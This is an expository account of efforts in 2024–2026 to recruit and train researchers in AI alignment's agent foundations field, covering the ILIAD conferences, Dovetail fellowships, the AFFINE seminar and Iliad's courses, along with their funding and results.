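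The field kept its name, and both the conference series at Carnegie Mellon and the new team at Resolution call their subject agent foundations. But the organization Iliad gave the field some features of an academic subject, beginning with a conference.

### Conferences and reviewed papers

Iliad (2024) invited people to a free five-day meeting in Berkeley that August, also called ILIAD. Agent foundations was one of four announced topics. The others included computational mechanics, a field from physics that studies how much of a system's past one needs to know to predict its future, and Watanabe's theory of learning. The listed speakers included Garrabrant, Wentworth and Kosoy, along with the physicist James Crutchfield and the mathematician Daniel Murfet.

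About 120 people came to ILIAD, and the organizers published nine of their papers as *Proceedings of ILIAD*. The organizers had worried most about getting enough submissions, but they did. The problems were in reviewing. Each submitter was assigned two papers at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the issue took more than eight months. For the second issue, the organizers planned to pay reviewers about $200 each, finish within two months, and make every accepted paper visible to Google Scholar.

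The conference shows that academics would come when the invitation covered subjects they already worked on. In the 2023 discussion, Murfet was the example of an academic who joined because his field was plainly relevant. But he applied algebraic geometry to neural networks and did not take up the problems on MIRI's agenda. The nine papers gave people who were already attending something to put on a CV, so they are weak evidence about whether a better venue attracts outsiders.

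Attendance at ILIAD did not obviously grow. Iliad (2025) again planned for "100+" people at the second conference, though that figure may reflect the organizers' choice of venue and budget. The separate Agent Foundations conference, which held its third meeting in March 2026, planned for about a third as many. People can attend for five days without leaving their jobs, so attendance at either series is a better measure of interest than of recruitment.

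### Dovetail's paid apprenticeships

Alex Altair hopes there will be as many agent foundations researchers as there once were nuclear physicists or cosmologists. In September 2024 he advertised a fellowship at Dovetail, funded by a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker linked to effective altruism. The fellowship offered pay, a mentor and colleagues with the same interests, all of which the 2022 post about breaking into the field had said were missing.

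Fourteen people applied to the Dovetail fellowship. Altair interviewed four and accepted three. A fourth fellow carried over from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers join a researcher's project for a few months. In his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), he wrote that he was "blown away by the quality of applicants" and wished he had more money to give out. Some of those he turned down knew too little mathematics, and others were so advanced that he thought he could not help them.

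Altair advertised beyond the community around LessWrong and agent foundations. Some applicants already belonged to that community. The others seemed to be applying to everything related to AI rather than looking for this research in particular, and Altair suspected they had seen the advertisement in large online workspaces.

Dovetail's *Contributors* page describes four people in the first round. Alfred Harwood had a physics PhD from University College London and became interested in agent foundations through AI Safety Camp. José Pedro Faustino, a mathematics and computer science undergraduate in São Paulo, first heard of AI safety at a camp for Brazilian students that covered effective altruism. The other two were an undergraduate at Harvard and a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Altair had been a MIRI fellow and a MATS scholar. The fellowship therefore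 reached people on three continents, but at least some came by the same route as earlier recruits.

By early 2025 the fellows had written four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and no papers. They needed about three months to learn enough to start, which was the full length of the original fellowship, so Altair extended it by four months. He noted that comparable projects elsewhere produced papers in three months. Most of those projects centered on an experiment or had a leader with an established body of work to draw on.

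Altair also blamed himself. Because he let each fellow choose a different project, he could not keep up with all four. MIRI had worried about this problem when it kept its hiring bar high. But because Altair published his mistakes, people outside the field could at least see the problem in his case.

For its next round, Dovetail (2025) had new funding from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to hire four to six people for ten weeks, at a rate of £36,000 a year, with the chance of staying for a year. Harwood and Altair, who were leading the group, would consider anyone from a keen undergraduate to a postdoctoral researcher. They asked for mathematical maturity rather than knowledge of the field, because "no one is an expert in agent foundations". They also paid £200 to applicants who reached the project proposal stage.

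The advertisement listed specific problems, which earlier newcomers had rarely found. One came from a theorem by Richens and colleagues that a policy able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. Dovetail asked for a version with a more plausible set of goals. Santiago Cifuentes started in November 2025 and by the end of January had a talk ready on two extensions of the theorem, one to agents that do not always act the same way in the same situation and the other to environments that an agent can only partly observe. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists four other projects and notes that more were to come.

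A newcomer could reach a result in about three months when someone else had already stated a precise theorem to extend. This is good evidence that clear problems help, but pay and leadership had also changed since the first round, and one successful project proves little.

The second round also drew fellows from a slightly wider range of subjects, including computational neuroscience and the philosophy of physics. Two of six fellows who introduced themselves on LessWrong had been reading the forum silently since 2023 or 2024, and a third had known about it for only a year or so. The others did not say how they had found it.

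### AFFINE and the search for a home

When the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, supporters of its research wanted an organization that could hold the members' grants and give them colleagues. The team had no agreed leader or agenda, so the supporters first planned an umbrella organization for individual researchers. They set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) and applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but received only small amounts. One supporter involved still hoped that somebody would start a more structured organization or come and improve AFFINE.

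By 2026 AFFINE was training newcomers instead. Its *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to bring about 35 people to Hostačov, a Czech chateau. The organizer, Mateusz Bagiński, had studied cognitive science and worked as a programmer. In 2024 he took a fellowship at PIBBSS, a program that brings researchers from other subjects into alignment. His mentor there was Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI. Applicants needed no knowledge of AI safety. The organizers wanted people with strong technical ability, whether in mathematics, finance or philosophy, who would care about saving the world if they thought it was in danger.

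Richard Ngo liked the project but thought some of these criteria might shut out the best candidates. He thought that selecting for people who want to save the world tends to find people with effective altruists' motives, who are worse at open-ended theory. He wanted participants to leave with a sense of why alignment is interesting, because thinking about how hard a problem is doesn't help anyone come up with ideas. One of the organizers agreed that curiosity mattered but still wanted nearly everyone to take the danger seriously, to give the group some momentum.

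The AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026, paid for by a private funder. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to follow it remotely. The mentors included Demski, Kosoy, Ngo and Kaarel Hänni, so a newcomer could spend a month with several of the field's best-known researchers without first passing MIRI's hiring process.

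AFFINE's organizers also tried to get around the shortage of mentors by building an app in which participants could mark the topics they were ready to explain. Most of the learning happened between participants, often at a whiteboard. *AFFINE a retrospective* says the organizers would schedule less next time to leave more room for participants to learn from each other.

The thirty participants were harder to free from the pressure to produce something. The organizers had told them that nobody would judge them on output, but they did not believe it and tried to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. Halfway through, the organizers held a compulsory meeting to tell everyone to stop concentrating on easily recognizable results. One participant, who had never heard of another event doing this, called this the best AI safety event they had attended. So the preference for visible progress,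 which Wentworth traced to funders, had already become a habit that persisted without a grant deadline.

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research and later mentored at the seminar, had warned of a related problem while AFFINE was raising money. He could not get his students to seriously attack the hard questions. They turned to something easier or studied linear algebra, which may be difficult but has a clear path. Bagiński replied that his team knew about this and would try to teach the missing skills, but did not expect most people to acquire them.

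A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. These ratings come from people who had chosen to attend and enjoyed the month, and AFFINE has not published how many now do research. Some participants never intended to do research. Several worked, or wanted to work, in governance or public communication. The organizers at first thought selecting them was a mistake but later saw it as a benefit, because these participants said the theory had helped them more than events about governance.

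### Getting in and staying in

The organizers had designed the seminar as the start of a longer fellowship, in which about ten participants would continue for another 11 months. The whole program would cost up to $1.6 million, or roughly $240,000 for a version with a few people on minimal stipends. Benson-Tilsen, who worked at MIRI for about seven years, urged funders to pay for at least the cheaper version. He thought people need several years to learn to approach the core of alignment, with little feedback along the way, so the groundwork laid in a month might go to waste without further support.

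The longer fellowship was still only a plan in the summer of 2026, when AFFINE asked for money to pay its three core staff the minimum wage for two months while they prepared a second seminar, scheduled for January. It received $10,000.

The table compares the main efforts for which some count exists.

| Program | Obstacle it lowered | People | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD, 2024 | No suitable venue, little contact with academics | About 120 attendees | Nine reviewed papers, annual conferences |
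| Dovetail, 2024–25 | No paid place to learn | 4 fellows; 14 applicants | Explanations, two small results; Harwood became a leader of the group |
| Dovetail, 2025–26 | No paid place to learn, unclear problems | 4 to 6 places planned | At least five projects, some with new theorems |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | No taught course | 16 students; 40 applicants | Courses on a similar plan through November |
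| AFFINE, 2026 | Pressure for quick results, few mentors | 30 participants | A second seminar planned for January |

Each time organizers offered places, people took them, which is evidence against the view that hardly anyone is willing or able to start. The lack of paid places had kept some people out, since Dovetail's fellows were doing work that no employer would have paid them for in 2022.

Dovetail and the Iliad Intensive drew few applicants. Dovetail accepted about one in five and the Iliad Intensive two in five, while many AI safety fellowships are far more selective. An organizer told one prospective applicant that courses in calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, would probably have been enough to get into the April course. Even with more money, Dovetail could have added only a handful of people from its 14 applicants, whereas a program that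 turns away hundreds of good candidates could grow as soon as it found funding.

AFFINE is the exception, as it had more suitable applicants than places, though the number who applied is not public. It also had the broadest invitation, offering to teach people about superintelligence alignment, not agent foundations specifically. Applicants might have been attracted by the subject, the mentors or a free month in a chateau.

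The general growth of AI safety could explain much of the rest. When Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, opened a fund for alignment research of all kinds, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Compared with that, forty people applying to study the mathematics of alignment is no sign that agent foundations had become popular. It may have grown only as a small part of the wider growth in AI safety.

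Some of the largest programs hardly teach agent foundations. MATS (2026) now runs three fellowships a year, and the mentors named in its autumn advertisement come mainly from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and similar groups. Altair went through MATS, and Wentworth has mentored there, so the program had room for theory. But Lucius Bushnaq, who endorsed the AFFINE seminar, often got the impression from recent MATS graduates that they had not even heard the basic case for why alignment might be hard. Hänni was harsher, and thought most programs other than PIBBSS trained people to code for AI companies and write conference papers. Both men were recommending a rival program to funders, so they had reason to stress what the others lacked. Still, the boom in applications to MATS did not raise the number of full-time agent foundations researchers, so newcomers to AI safety do not move into agent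 foundations on their own.

Money to train newcomers has also gone mainly elsewhere. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other efforts to bring people into the field, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. AFFINE's most ambitious budget was about 3% of that. More than 200 people have gone through the fellowship that Anthropic started in early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. Altair's fellows had nothing comparable to show future employers.

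So the programs have made it much easier to enter the field but have done less to help people stay, and few offer a second year. The best-documented careers belong to people who went on to train others, such as Harwood at Dovetail and Bagiński at AFFINE. Their training work is useful in a field with so few mentors, but it hasn't yet led to many people doing the research full-time.

### Recruitment in late 2026

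Iliad was probably the largest recruiter of mathematicians into alignment theory by the end of 2026. Its research residency with PIBBSS, advertised in *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* (2025), offered people at PhD or postdoctoral level six weeks and $6,000 to $15,000 to develop a proposal, with help finding funding afterwards. This was the closest anyone came to Reverse MATS, though the academics worked with established mentors rather than well-read juniors.

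In 2026 Iliad added the Intensive, a full-time course with more mathematics and less coding than similar courses for engineers, and a longer fellowship with individual mentors. *Announcing* (2026) says Iliad would choose applicants by "estimated mathematical strength". Iliad originally planned one fellowship in the summer and another in the autumn. It then added three more cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because of the number and quality of the applicants and because its organizers thought advanced AI might arrive soon (Iliad, 2026). It also advertised for an outreach specialist to build relationships with researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science.

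Iliad's *Announcing* lists agent foundations as one of several subjects in the Intensive, alongside learning theory, interpretability and AI debate. Iliad scheduled six Intensives for 2026. If each took 16 people, as in April, about 100 people took the course that year. If one in twenty of them went on to work full-time on agent foundations, that would be five people, as many as Resolution's whole team. The field is now so small that five more researchers would noticeably increase its size, but they would need funding.

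Dovetail's prospects narrowed because its funder required applicants to live in the UK and it could extend fellowships only if more money came in (Dovetail 2026). A new organization, AIXI Labs, is building on Hutter's ideal agent and the mathematics behind Solomonoff's scheme. Its founders want to strengthen the technical argument that superintelligence would be dangerous and to build prototypes of safeguards based on the theory. They are also interested in systems that keep learning as they act, so newcomers may be able to test their ideas on working programs, something Altair's fellows mostly could not do.

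The organizers have a new reason to look for people with unusual judgment because of AI systems. Demski has said that with Claude 4.8 he feels he can "just keep going and keep making progress". AFFINE's organizers expect such systems to take over precisely stated problems, leaving people to decide which problems are worth stating. If they are right, work like the clear exercises that helped Dovetail's second round get started will become less useful as a career, and choosing problems, the skill that programs have found hardest to teach, will matter more.
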